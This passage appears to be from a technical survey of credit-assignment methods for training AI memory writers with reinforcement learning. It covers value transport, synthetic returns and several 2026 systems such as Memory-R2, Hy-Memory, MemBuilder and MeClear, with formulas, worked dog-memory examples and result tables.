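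In another task, the agent must pick up a key that opens a door half a minute later. It does not need to recall anything at the door, since walking towards it is best with or without the key. The agent still learned to pick up the key, because it consulted its memory of the first room to predict whether a reward was coming. Value transport rewards an early event in the same way whether the event gave the agent information or changed the world it would later face. For a memory writer, it would reward both notes that inform a later session and notes that steer one.

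In a system with a text memory, the counterpart to these reads is the retriever's record of which entries it returned. But that record covers only entries that still exist. If the writer deletes the Buddy entry, the retriever in session 20 returns the Scout entry, which gets the blame even though it is true. Hung and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent's memory keeps every moment of an episode.

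Value transport has drawbacks even in its original setting. Hung and colleagues found that it slightly lowered the score on a task that didn't require assigning credit over long delays. It never triggered in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must find an elaborate sequence of actions by chance before any reward appears. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that, unlike RUDDER, it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

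### Synthetic returns and hindsight credit

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, treat the problem as a regression. They fit the reward at each moment with a sum of contributions from all earlier states:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

The term $b$ accounts for the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself, and the gate $g$ picks out the moments when earlier states affect the reward. After fitting, $c(s)$ estimates how much being in state $s$ adds to a later reward, however far away. The agent receives this estimate as a bonus as soon as it enters the state.

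One test used a version of Catch in which a paddle catches falling balls and the whole reward for 20 balls arrives at the end. The agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million, even with its best discount factor, 0.99. The method also reached human performance on Atari Skiing with 25 times fewer steps than the previous record, though the published learning curves for that game show only the four best runs.

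The gate assumes that past states contribute to a single later moment. That suits Catch with a single reward at the end, but a good memory entry about a user's allergies might help in twenty separate sessions.

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and looks back. As Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, describes it, the method learns which action was probably responsible, given what happened. In the version that looks at the return $Z$, Bayes' rule gives the advantage of an action $a$ as the average, over episodes that contain it, of

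$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a \mid Z)}\right) Z$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how likely the agent was to take the action and $h(a \mid Z)$ is how likely it looks once the return is known. Suppose the writer updates Buddy to two dogs in half of all rollouts, but in every rollout that ends with the right answer. The factor for that write is $1 - 0.5/1 = 0.5$ in a successful rollout. A note about the user's job that is equally common in all rollouts gets $1 - 0.5/0.5 = 0$. This separates the two cleanly, provided that someone can estimate $h$ for free text, where almost every write is unique.

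How much the "outcome" includes also matters. If it included the finished memory bank, most of the writes that produced it could be inferred from the bank, and nearly all of them would appear responsible for the reward. Selvakumar notes that a later method, COCOA, reduces such spurious credit by using only the rewarding event as the outcome.

### A small discount factor doesn't bound the planning horizon

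In the 2018 preprint of the value-transport paper, Hung and colleagues report using a discount factor of 0.96 throughout with transport. The agent took 15 steps a second, so a 30-second delay was 450 steps. Over that delay, ordinary discounting leaves $0.96^{450}$, or about one hundred-millionth, of the reward. By the rule of thumb, the agent should have planned less than two seconds ahead. Yet it learned to prepare for events more than half a minute later, because transport multiplies the predicted value by $\alpha$ once per jump instead of by $\gamma$ once per step.

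Jumps can also be chained. In a longer task, the agent fetched a key, later used it to see a coloured square behind a door, and then had to pick the matching square. One jump carried value from the final choice back to the door, and a second carried it from the door back to the key. Each jump keeps up to 0.9 of the value, so two keep up to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, however many steps lie between.

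Synthetic returns and RUDDER can do the same. Raposo and colleagues built a task with a discount factor of zero between the agent's actions and the reward, and synthetic returns still taught the agent to visit the state that triggered the reward. With perfect RUDDER rewards, an agent could ignore all future rewards and still prepare for the end of the episode.

So $\gamma$ alone doesn't show how far ahead training rewards a memory writer for planning. Finding out requires tracing every route by which a later result can affect the reward for an earlier write. A designer who wants a short horizon has to limit those routes too, for instance by capping how far back transport can carry reward.

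### MERLIN and the case for prediction

The methods so far use reward to train what an agent remembers. In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018), an agent called MERLIN instead learns what to store by predicting its observations. The reasoning is that reward is a poor training signal for memory because it arrives late and as a single number, while observations are detailed and arrive at every step. A memory trained on observations therefore gets immediate feedback, and it can store information before its use is known.

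*A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) outlines the design of MERLIN. One part of the system predicts what comes next and revises its summary when the observation arrives, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the revision. MERLIN stores these summaries in an external memory, which the part that chooses actions also uses.

The main evidence is that agents whose memory learned only from reward were worse than MERLIN at writing essential information. MERLIN learned to explore mazes and find its way back to hidden platforms from any starting point. In a test that put an unrelated task between a cue and a choice of direction, a simple classifier could predict the correct direction almost perfectly from what MERLIN read out of its memory. However, some of the reward-trained agents improved on a few tasks when training carried errors back over a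 stretch ten times longer than MERLIN's 1.3 seconds, so part of their weakness came from the shorter stretch.

Hung and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a simplified version of MERLIN. In an easier version of their task, the coloured square is directly in front of the agent at the start, so the agent only has to remember the colour. The agent that also learned to reconstruct its observations learned the task in about as many episodes with a 60-second delay as with none. An agent with the same kind of memory but no reconstruction objective did worse as the delay grew.

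This is good evidence that prediction helps a network form memories it can use later. But the same reconstructing agent failed when it had to find the square itself, until value transport carried reward back to the search. Prediction trained the agent to encode what it saw, but it needed reward to learn what was worth seeing. These agents also stored every moment, so they never had to choose what to keep. A language model can already put a fact into usable words before any memory training, but it mostly lacks the judgement to choose among facts. MERLIN's argument is weaker here, because much of what is predictable in a conversation will never matter again.

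### What language-model researchers took over

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, on credit assignment for language models. The methods assign credit to tokens, reasoning steps, whole turns, tool calls and memory operations. Peshkin and colleagues had earlier treated changes to memory bits as actions that can earn credit. Some of the surveyed methods use hindsight analysis, now often to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Others, like RUDDER, aim to divide a final reward among steps. These include process reward models, which score intermediate steps, and methods that divide the reward using Shapley values.

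Selvakumar's method resembles value transport. It marks the turns in which an agent's tool call changed something, then uses similarity search over those turns to decide how much credit to give each one. It combines this credit with the usual advantage for the whole rollout. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks carried out through tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 45.8% of tasks, compared with 35.4% for one trained with the rollout advantage alone. Selvakumar trained each version only once, so chance could explain the difference.

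Zhang also raises an objection that applies to most of the methods above. Predictors, regressions and retrieval weights capture what correlates with reward, which may differ from what causes it. Suppose a user's mood affects both whether the writer makes a certain note and how the next session would go without it, and every recorded session ends well. These records are consistent with the note helping and with it doing harm, so no amount of such data can determine even the sign of its credit. One remedy is to return to the exact situation before the write, try an alternative, and run both versions under the same conditions. With a fixed transcript and a frozen reader, this requires little more than a copy of the memory bank, but it is harder in a live session because the user can't be returned to an earlier state.

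## Dividing a late reward among sessions when each run writes a different memory

Copying the memory bank and rerunning a session from the copy is useful because rollouts of the same conversation soon have different banks. Two rollouts start session 1 with an empty bank. If one records Buddy and the other doesn't, they start session 2 with different banks, and every later write builds on that rollout's own bank. GRPO still compares their final scores as if they had started every session with the same bank.

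### How an early write distorts the credit for a later one

Suppose two of four rollouts of the dog conversation record Buddy in session 1 and the other two don't. In session 5, one rollout from each pair adds a correct entry about Scout and the other writes nothing.

| Session 1 | Session 5 | Answer in session 20 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records Buddy | Adds Scout | Two | 1 | +1.73 |
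| Records Buddy | Writes nothing | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| Misses Buddy | Adds Scout | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| Misses Buddy | Writes nothing | Unknown | 0 | −0.58 |

Adding Scout is the right decision in both the first and third rollouts, but training reinforces it in one and discourages it in the other because of something the writer did four sessions earlier. On average, adding Scout still scores higher, at +0.58 versus −0.58 for writing nothing, but a real history has dozens of earlier writes, any of which can change the result.

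In *Memory-R2*, Yan and colleagues call such comparisons unfair and the resulting credit "noisy or biased". Noise is probably the bigger problem. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) define "inherited utility" as the part of a bank's score that comes from what it held before the latest write. They prove that subtracting this part leaves the expected training update unchanged, because the latest write can't affect it. Differences in inherited utility should therefore average out over enough rollouts, but they make the required number large.

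Their method removes it by scoring the bank just before and just after each write, on the same questions and with the same frozen reader. If $F_{t,j}$ is the score on question $j$ of the bank after write $t$, the gain from that write is

$$MG_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

where the sum covers the current question and all later ones. Suppose the bank can answer "What does Andrew enjoy doing with Buddy?" before session 5 and can't answer it after the mistaken deletion. The difference is −1, and it goes to session 5, where the mistake happened. Training then pays each write its own gain plus the gains of the writes after it, since they start from the bank it left.

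With 20 writes and one question set per write, the reader has to work through about 230 combinations of bank and question set instead of 20. Tang and colleagues tested the method only on extracting information from documents, with a memory of at most 256 tokens. Compared with the untrained writer, it raised the F1 score for finding related entities from 15.5 to 26.5 and cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well on months of conversation.

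### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

With a right-or-wrong reward, $n$ rollouts that each succeed with probability $p$ all get the same score with probability

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

Eight rollouts at $p = 0.9$ tie about 43% of the time, so nearly half of the computation gives the writer no training signal. The problem gets worse as training succeeds. The same group ties less than 1% of the time at $p = 0.5$ but 78% of the time at $p = 0.97$. Doubling the group to sixteen reduces ties at $p = 0.9$ to 19% but takes twice the computation.

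He, Lin and colleagues (2026) hit the opposite extreme of the same formula in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They trained a reader on a single GPU, which had room for groups of only four, and rewarded exact matches with the reference answer. None of the answers matched, so the task reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps. Switching to token F1, which gives partial credit, fixed this immediately. They recommend graded rewards for anyone who can't run large groups, and this advice should carry over to writers, since the same formula applies to them.

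A graded reward can still produce ties. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, give every rollout's bank the same quiz after each session and use the fraction of correct answers as the outcome reward. Nearly half of their groups still tie, and their trainer skips those groups when it learns from the outcome. A tie can happen, for example, when a short session contains only one fact worth keeping and every rollout keeps it, so the banks are equally good.

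Dividing a long conversation into sessions can therefore give the trainer more information about where a score came from, but it can also cause more ties because each score is based on fewer questions.

### Memory-R2: a final score for each session, plus local reruns

In Memory-R2, from May 2026, the writer is one 7-billion-parameter model with two roles. As the extractor, it picks facts out of a piece of dialogue, and as the manager, it decides whether to insert, update or delete memory entries. The reader, a frozen 120-billion-parameter model, answers the questions. Yan and colleagues chose a strong reader so that fewer of its errors would affect the writer's reward.

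One round of training goes as follows:

1. The writer works through the whole conversation 16 times, and the software keeps a copy of each rollout's bank before every session.
2. The reader answers all the questions from each rollout's final bank.
3. For each session, the trainer takes the questions whose evidence lies in that session and averages their token F1. It subtracts a penalty if the bank has grown too large. The writes in that session get an advantage based on how this score compares across the 16 rollouts.
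4. The trainer then selects each session with probability one half. For a selected session it picks one rollout, restores that rollout's bank from just before the session, and has the writer redo this session alone four times.
5. The reader answers the session's questions straight away from each of the four new banks, and the trainer compares these four scores only with one another.
6. Training uses the advantages from both comparisons.

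Leaving out the size penalty, the two rewards for session $t$ are

$$r^{\text{global}}_{t,i} = \text{QA}\big(M^{(i)}_T, Q_t\big), \qquad r^{\text{local}}_{t,j} = \text{QA}\big(M^{(i_0,j)}_t, Q_t\big)$$

where $Q_t$ is the set of questions with evidence in session $t$, $M^{(i)}_T$ is the final bank of rollout $i$, and $M^{(i_0,j)}_t$ is the bank right after rerun $j$, starting from the restored bank of rollout $i_0$.

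The global reward improves on a single shared score because a note about the user's job is no longer penalized when the dog question goes wrong. The local reward deals with luck from earlier sessions. If the restored bank contains Buddy, all four reruns of session 5 can produce "two", and differences between them come from session 5. If it doesn't contain Buddy, all four fail the dog question and the model learns nothing from it, which is at least better than learning something false.

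The local reruns also take fairly little compute. On a 32-session conversation, the 16 full rollouts require 512 session runs, and redoing half of the sessions four times adds 64, or an eighth more.

However, this scheme can leave a harmful deletion unpenalized. In the first section's example, one rollout correctly recorded two dogs in session 5 and then deleted the entry in session 12. The global reward penalizes session 5, because the evidence is there. The local reward credits the session 5 write, because the reader answers before the deletion. But neither reward penalizes session 12, since only questions with evidence in that session count towards it. The writer's prompt partly compensates by instructing the manager never to lose a fact unless new information explicitly contradicts it. The gap may also matter less on LoCoMo. Jia and colleagues point out that it has no overturned facts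 and puts no pressure on the size of the bank, so a writer has little reason to delete anything.

### What the curriculum contributes

Yan and colleagues train on the first 8 sessions of each conversation for ten epochs (passes through the data), then on 16 sessions for five epochs and on 32 for five more. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint that did best on a validation conversation. The training data comes from two LoCoMo conversations with 328 questions, and the results below are for seven others.

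| Training | F1 | Judge | Evidence missing from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 87.10 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO instead of global and local rewards | 46.62 | 82.76 | 10.2% |
| No curriculum | 24.12 | 45.99 | 46.5% |

The last column shows what share of the dialogue turns needed for the answers have no entry in the bank that refers to them. It measures only the writer's work, before the retriever or reader can add errors.

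The careful credit assignment adds 3 points of F1, a real gain given that repeated runs of the full method vary by about 0.6. The curriculum adds 25 points, so it makes sense to set that up first if time is limited.

Training directly on 32 sessions with the same amount of computation raised validation F1 to 0.47 before it fell to 0.27, while the curriculum run settled at around 0.50. The writer can therefore learn from long conversations directly, almost as well as with the curriculum, but it didn't maintain that performance. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the 25-point difference, at least on that one validation conversation. During the collapse, the share of missing evidence rose from below 10% to over 70%, while the memory bank first grew and then shrank erratically.

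Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to early mistakes that spread from session to session and degrade the memory bank. The gap described above could also contribute, because a late session isn't penalized for removing old entries, and a 32-session conversation has many more of them to remove than an 8-session one. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, but logging which session removes each lost fact would help to check it.

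The team also trained the two roles separately. Training only the manager gave an F1 of 45.3, and training only the extractor gave 28.3. This suggests that leaving the manager untrained lowers F1 far more than leaving the extractor untrained, although the team concludes the opposite in the paper.

### Hy-Memory: short windows and a score for every chunk

A full rollout becomes impractical when a history has hundreds of sessions. For Hy-Memory-30B-A3B, Fei and colleagues at Tencent split the history into chunks, each holding roughly ten turns from a single session. They train on one window of at most five consecutive chunks at a time, and a window can span several sessions.

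Before reinforcement learning, the writer is trained with feedback from a larger model in the same family. It writes memories inside existing frameworks, such as Mem0, and the larger model grades them word by word. This avoids wasting rollouts on malformed output. Eight rollouts then start from copies of the same bank, each writes all the chunks in the window, and the frozen reader answers questions from the eight resulting banks.

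The questions come in two kinds. Per-chunk probes cover facts that one chunk introduced, such as an exact name or number, and their average score goes to that chunk. The model that writes the probes is given the chunk's full text but only a list of facts from the two chunks before it. Giving it the entire history used 33 times as many input tokens and produced vaguer questions, with fewer names and numbers.

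Cross-chunk questions need evidence from several chunks. For each question, the training data lists the "gold facts" a correct answer draws on and the chunk that introduced each one. A judge model uses this list, which is not shown to the reader, to assess how much of each chunk's evidence the answer recovered. If a question depends on chunks 1 and 4 and the answer gets only the part from chunk 4 right, only chunk 4 gets credit.

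With the published settings, the score for chunk $t$ is

$$s[t] = \text{probes}[t] + 2\,\text{cross}[t] - 0.3\,\text{growth}[t]$$

Some probes are "traps" about material the writer should have left out, and the last term penalizes a bank that grows too fast. The general formula also lets later chunks' probe scores count towards earlier chunks, but the team set the discount factor for those later scores to zero and relied on the gold facts to carry delayed credit within a window.

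The trainer compares each chunk's score only with the scores of the same chunk in the other rollouts. Here is an invented example with four rollouts and three chunks, with advantages in brackets:

| Rollout | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 (+1.41) | 1.0 (−0.82) | 1.9 (+0.45) | 5.3 |
| B | 1.6 (0) | 2.2 (+1.63) | 1.3 (−0.45) | 5.1 |
| C | 1.6 (0) | 1.0 (−0.82) | 2.5 (+1.34) | 5.1 |
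| D | 0.8 (−1.41) | 1.4 (0) | 0.7 (−1.34) | 2.9 |

Rollout A has the best total, but training discourages its writes for chunk 2. With a single score per rollout, training would have reinforced all three sets of writes.

The trainer then starts all eight rollouts in the next window from rollout A's bank and discards the other banks. The banks still diverge within a window, but for at most five chunks.

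Promoting the best of eight banks means the writer sees fewer of its own mistakes in training than it will in deployment, where it gets one attempt at each session. Jia and colleagues also carry one bank forward, but they pick it at random to avoid this problem. Random choice looks like the safer default, although neither team reports comparing the two.

Using gold facts to assign credit can miss mistaken deletions, a problem Memory-R2 also has. Suppose Buddy and Scout appear in different chunks of one window, and the writer deletes Buddy when Scout arrives. The reader answers "one dog, Scout". The judge finds Scout's chunk represented and Buddy's missing, so Scout's chunk gets the credit despite the mistaken deletion, and Buddy's gets the blame even though its write was good. If Buddy came up in an earlier window, losing that entry doesn't reduce the current chunk's reward through this route.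 Some probes test whether the bank still holds both a new state and the one before it, which should catch some of these deletions. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a fact doesn't prove which write was responsible, and that training can't go back to correct a mistake from an earlier window.

### How much the Hy-Memory results show

The trained writer's narrow overall lead over Claude Opus 5, 55.49 to 54.62, hides large differences between the four memory frameworks:

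| Framework | Hy-Memory-30B-A3B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 54.02 | 53.43 |
| Hy-Memory | 60.55 | 60.53 |
| MemOS | 50.51 | 50.50 |
| EverMemOS | 56.89 | 54.04 |

Fei and colleagues treat the margins of 0.02 points on Hy-Memory and 0.01 points on MemOS as ties. The clearest win is on EverMemOS, which they kept out of training. This suggests that the memory writer learned something that applies beyond the frameworks it trained in.

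The trained writer's wins come mainly from travel planning and questions about code. On LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test memory for conversations, Claude Opus 5 scored higher in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one. With Mem0, Opus 5 scored 69.5 on LoCoMo and the trained writer scored 59.5. So the trained writer may not write better notes than Opus 5 for a chat assistant.

The design makes sense and the evidence so far supports the method as a whole, but it is also unclear which part of the training produced the gain. The rise of almost 8 points over the starting model comes after both the teaching stage and the reinforcement learning, and the published results don't include the model after teaching alone. Fei and colleagues leave many comparisons to future work, including chunk-level against window-level advantages, gold facts against one shared score, and training with and without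 the growth penalty. They also haven't measured how many groups still tie.

Two of the bugs they list are easy to miss because neither stops training or shows up in the average reward. In one, the record of which output belonged to which chunk went missing, and the code gave every output the same score without warning. In the other, the bank failed to carry over between windows, yet the rewards still looked normal. The code should raise an error when that record is missing, and someone should check that a known entry survives from one window to the next.

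### MemBuilder: a quiz after every session

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids diverging banks by starting every rollout for a session from the same saved bank. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first builds a bank from each training conversation, and the software saves a copy after every session. To train on session 12, for example, the writer gets the new dialogue and the relevant entries from Claude's bank after session 11. It writes notes for session 12 in eight separate rollouts, and a reader immediately answers five questions about that session from each resulting bank.

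A stronger model, Claude 4.5 Opus, writes these questions in advance. Its input includes the session and related older entries, so the questions can cover connections between them. All eight rollouts start from the same bank every time, and each session is a separate training item that doesn't have to wait for the one before it.

The drawback is that the writer always starts from a good memory bank that it didn't write. It never has to deal with the effects of its own badly worded or missing entries from earlier sessions, as it will in use. Fei and colleagues carry the writer's own banks forward for this reason.

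The writer itself has 4 billion parameters. On LoCoMo, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the reader, it produced these results:

| Training | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.07 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.31 |
| Imitation of Claude only | 81.74 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.23 |

For comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 82.61 when it wrote the notes itself. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score above its teacher's, but most of the improvement came from imitation.

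Shen and colleagues also tried rewarding only some of the sessions. When they rewarded one session in eight, accuracy fell to 80.92, slightly worse than imitation alone. They think this explains why earlier systems with a single final reward did poorly. The test is only partly fair, because a session without a quiz in this experiment gets no task reward at all, whereas a final reward reaches every session in some form. It is safer to conclude that more frequent feedback helps when the number of training passes stays the same.

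MemBuilder also roughly divides credit within a session. Its bank has several kinds of memory, and training multiplies the update by four for whichever searchable kind the retriever returned most often. In a smaller experiment, this raised accuracy from 82.8 to 84.0. However, a retrieved entry may not have helped, and the multiplier increases the blame after a bad quiz as well as the credit after a good one.

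### Tree-based credit for several memory models

Some systems divide the writer's work between models, with one that builds notes and another that summarizes them before a third answers. If the answer is wrong, the trainer has to divide the blame among models as well as sessions. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, do this by branching. The builder produces $G$ versions of the notes, the summarizer produces $J$ summaries of each version, and the responder gives $K$ answers for each summary. The credit for an output is the average reward of all the answers that descend from it:

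$$\hat Q_{\text{builder}}^{\,i} = \frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{i,j,k}, \qquad \hat Q_{\text{summarizer}}^{\,i,j} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{i,j,k}$$

The other summaries of the same notes also count, so a good set of notes is no longer penalized just because one summary dropped a detail. The builder's credit also includes a term meant to penalize long notes. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, so anyone copying the formula should check that the term lowers the score.

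On PersonaMem, a benchmark of questions about users' changing preferences, the method's accuracy was 0.69, 0.75 and 0.71 with histories of 32,000, 128,000 and 1 million tokens. When all three models shared one final reward instead, accuracy was 0.60, 0.64 and 0.60. Removing the tree-based credit from only the builder or only the summarizer also lowered accuracy at all three lengths.

These long histories appear only in testing. In training, each question comes with only the session that contains its answer, so Mao and colleagues divide credit among models but not among sessions. Extending the tree to sessions would take a lot of compute. With only two branches per session, a 20-session conversation would have over a million endings. Memory-R2's local reruns can be seen as a pruned version of that tree, because they branch at one session and score the result immediately, without continuing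 to later sessions.

### Choosing a method

None of these four teams compares its method with any of the others, and they use different readers, judges and question sets, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. The choice of method depends mostly on how long the histories are and how much compute is available for training.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
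| Up to about eight sessions, one or two GPUs | One graded final score over many questions, shared by all writes | Noisy credit, and small groups that often tie |
| Dozens of sessions, but no budget for full rollouts | Session quizzes from a prepared bank, as in Shen and colleagues | A strong model to build the banks and write questions; no practice with the writer's own mistakes |
| Dozens of sessions, and questions labelled with their evidence | Final scores per session, local reruns and a curriculum, as in Yan and colleagues | Many complete runs through every conversation |
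| Hundreds of sessions, or a history with no fixed end | Windows with chunk scores, as in Fei and colleagues | A large set of annotated questions, and no credit between windows |
| Several models that share the work, short training histories | Branching, as in Mao and colleagues | Runs that multiply with every model in the chain |

"No budget for full rollouts" can mean different amounts of compute. Shen and colleagues trained their small memory writer on 32 GPUs for about 70 hours, and Fei and colleagues used 128 GPUs.

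Before trying any of the more elaborate schemes, it makes sense to train on eight sessions with a graded reward and log both the share of groups that tie and the share of needed evidence missing from the final bank. If many groups tie, more questions per session will probably help more than a better way of dividing the reward. If evidence is missing, the next step is to check whether the writer never stored it or deleted it later, because rewards based on where the evidence lies will assign the penalty for a deletion to the wrong session.

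## Measuring what one memory entry contributed to a later success

A session can contain a dozen writes, and most of the methods described so far give them all the same credit. To divide the credit among them, a trainer has to know which entries made the later answer right. Suppose the bank contains "The user adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout", and the reader answers "two" in session 20. The trainer can check the retrieval log to confirm that the retriever returned this entry, and a judge can read the entry to confirm that it contained the evidence. But the reader might have answered "two" anyway, from some other entry. The claim that this entry changed the result is counterfactual, because it depends on what the reader would have answered without the entry.

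MemBuilder's extra weight for often-retrieved memories relies on the first kind of evidence, and Hy-Memory's gold facts rely on the second. Testing the counterfactual claim usually takes at least one more run.

### Credit by association

The scoring method that needs the least compute is to average the results of every episode in which the retriever returned the entry. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) tested this on language-model agents that manage investment portfolios and learn from notes on earlier decisions. On each date, the retriever returned four notes, and the agent drafted a decision with every subset of them. All the drafts for one date faced the same market, so comparing those with and without a note estimates the note's effect.

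Across three benchmarks, the average result of the drafts that used a note had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the market, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with what the note changed. A note retrieved just before a rally therefore got credit for the rally. Finance is an extreme case because the market affects every decision made on a given date, but an assistant's memory has a milder version of the problem, since an entry retrieved mostly for easy questions will look valuable whether or not it helped.

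### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

Let $M$ be the set of $n$ entries given to the reader, and $v(S)$ the expected score when the reader gets only the subset $S$. Leave-one-out credit is the drop in score when one entry is missing:

$$d_i = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For entry $i$ it is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

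To measure entry $i$'s contribution, we give the reader the entries one at a time, record how much the score rises when entry $i$ is added, and average that rise over all possible orders of the entries.

Suppose entries A and B both record that the user has two dogs, and entry C records the user's job. The reader scores 1 on the dog question if it has A or B, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
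|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |
| **Leave-one-out credit** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Leave-one-out gives A and B zero credit each because deleting either one alone does no harm. But deleting both because of those zeros would lose the fact. Shapley values always add up to $v(M) - v(\emptyset)$, which is 1 here, so they can't all be zero.

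But an equal split may not be the right reward for a writer. If the writer made A in session 5 and B in session 12, B added nothing new but still gets half the credit. Three copies of A in session 12 would together get three quarters of it. The total stays at 1, but a trainer that scores sessions separately would reinforce the copying. Adding the entries in the order the writer made them avoids this, since A then gets 1 and B gets 0. The before-and-after gain that Tang and colleagues compute for each write works this way.

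### MeClear: duplicates that do harm

Leave-one-out misses redundant false entries in the same way, and the consequences are worse. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) considers two false entries. Either one alone lowers the score by $\Delta$, and having both lowers it no further. Removing one leaves the other in place, so both get a leave-one-out credit of 0. If the entries are added in random order, each has an even chance of coming first and causing the loss, so each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$.

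A method published in September 2026 first fixes the set of retrieved entries, so that later runs differ only in which entries it hides. It estimates each entry's Shapley value from 16 random orders and ranks the harmful entries. It then tries hiding the worst one, the worst two and so on, and selects the smallest set whose hiding gives the largest confirmed improvement. The hidden entries stay in the memory bank, because an entry that misleads the agent on this question may help with another.

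To test it, Yang and colleagues took LoCoMo questions that their agent reliably answered correctly and added false entries, written by another model, to its memory. Of 7,986 proposed additions, 1,178 caused the intended kind of failure, and the final test used 745 cases. "Recovery" means the agent answered correctly in two separate trials after the method removed what it judged harmful.

| Kind of fault | Cases | Recovery, leave-one-out | Recovery, MeClear |
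|---|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two false entries, either one enough to spoil the answer | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two entries that do harm only together | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |

The 92% is implied by leave-one-out's overall recovery of 56.8%, and it makes sense because removing either half of a harmful pair is enough. Nearly all of MeClear's advantage therefore comes from the duplicates. Leave-one-out was almost bound to fail on those, because the team kept a duplicate case only if the answer stayed wrong with either false entry alone. The experiment confirms that the blind spot affects real models, but it doesn't show how often ordinary memory banks contain such duplicates.

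The Shapley formula may not be essential either. ContextCite, an earlier method that removes random subsets of the context and fits a simple model to the results, recovered 81.5% of all cases with 32 subsets. MeClear recovered 82.3%, a difference within the noise. Testing entries in combination seems to be the important step. Both methods also need a way to score the answer, which is easier in training than in live use because the trainer has reference answers.

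### MemCredit: credit that depends on the other entries

In the duplicate example, B is worth 1 to a reader that has nothing else and 0 to a reader that already has A. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, keep these two numbers apart instead of averaging them. Their credit for entry $i$, given other entries $S$, is

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Leave-one-out is the special case in which $S$ contains all the other entries.

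They measured this credit in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with entries drawn from earlier steps of the same task. For each test, they picked an entry and added other entries at random, filling anywhere from none to all of what remained of the 500-token memory budget. They then ran the agent twice from the same saved state of the environment, once with the entry in the prompt and once without it.

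Of 1,041 such tests, 86.9% showed no effect on the result. The average credit was 0.176 just after the agent had failed at something and 0.029 otherwise. Across all the tests, the correlation between an entry's relevance to the current situation and its credit was −0.011. Most retrievers rank by relevance, so a high rank in the retrieval log is very weak evidence that an entry mattered.

Running every decision twice would take too much computation in use, so Guo and colleagues trained a small predictor of the credit. Its inputs include the entry's age and type, how much it overlaps with entries already chosen, and how full the budget is. At each step, the system adds the entry with the highest predicted credit per token, then rescores the rest, so a duplicate loses priority once the entry it duplicates is in the prompt.

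With 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.6% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.7% when a keyword search chose the entries and 82.8% for MemArbiter, the strongest competing method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 0.612 against MemArbiter's 0.586 and used about a third as many memory tokens.

The lead over MemArbiter on ALFWorld is five tasks. The 86.6% comes from a version that omits some of the predictor's inputs, which the team made its main version after it beat the full version's 84.3%. The predictor is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between predicted and measured credit on tasks it hadn't seen. Because the system adds one entry at a time, it can miss two entries that help only as a pair. For someone training a memory writer, the credit measurements are more useful than the selection system, since they suggest that most per-entry rewards would be zero.

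### What a retrieval log can't determine

The methods above all rely on extra runs, but a deployed assistant has only its log, which lists the entries retrieved in each episode and whether the episode succeeded. Systems usually retrieve the same number of entries in every episode. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that in this case the log can't determine the value of any entry, however long it grows.

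The proof assumes that the expected result depends only on the question and on which entries the retriever returned. An entry's value is its Shapley value, averaged over questions. Take a bank with two entries, A and B, and a retriever that always returns one. Episodes with A succeed 80% of the time and episodes with B succeed 60% of the time. If the entries' effects simply add up, both of these accounts fit the log:

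| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Success with nothing retrieved | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of A | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Value of B | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Predicted success with A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
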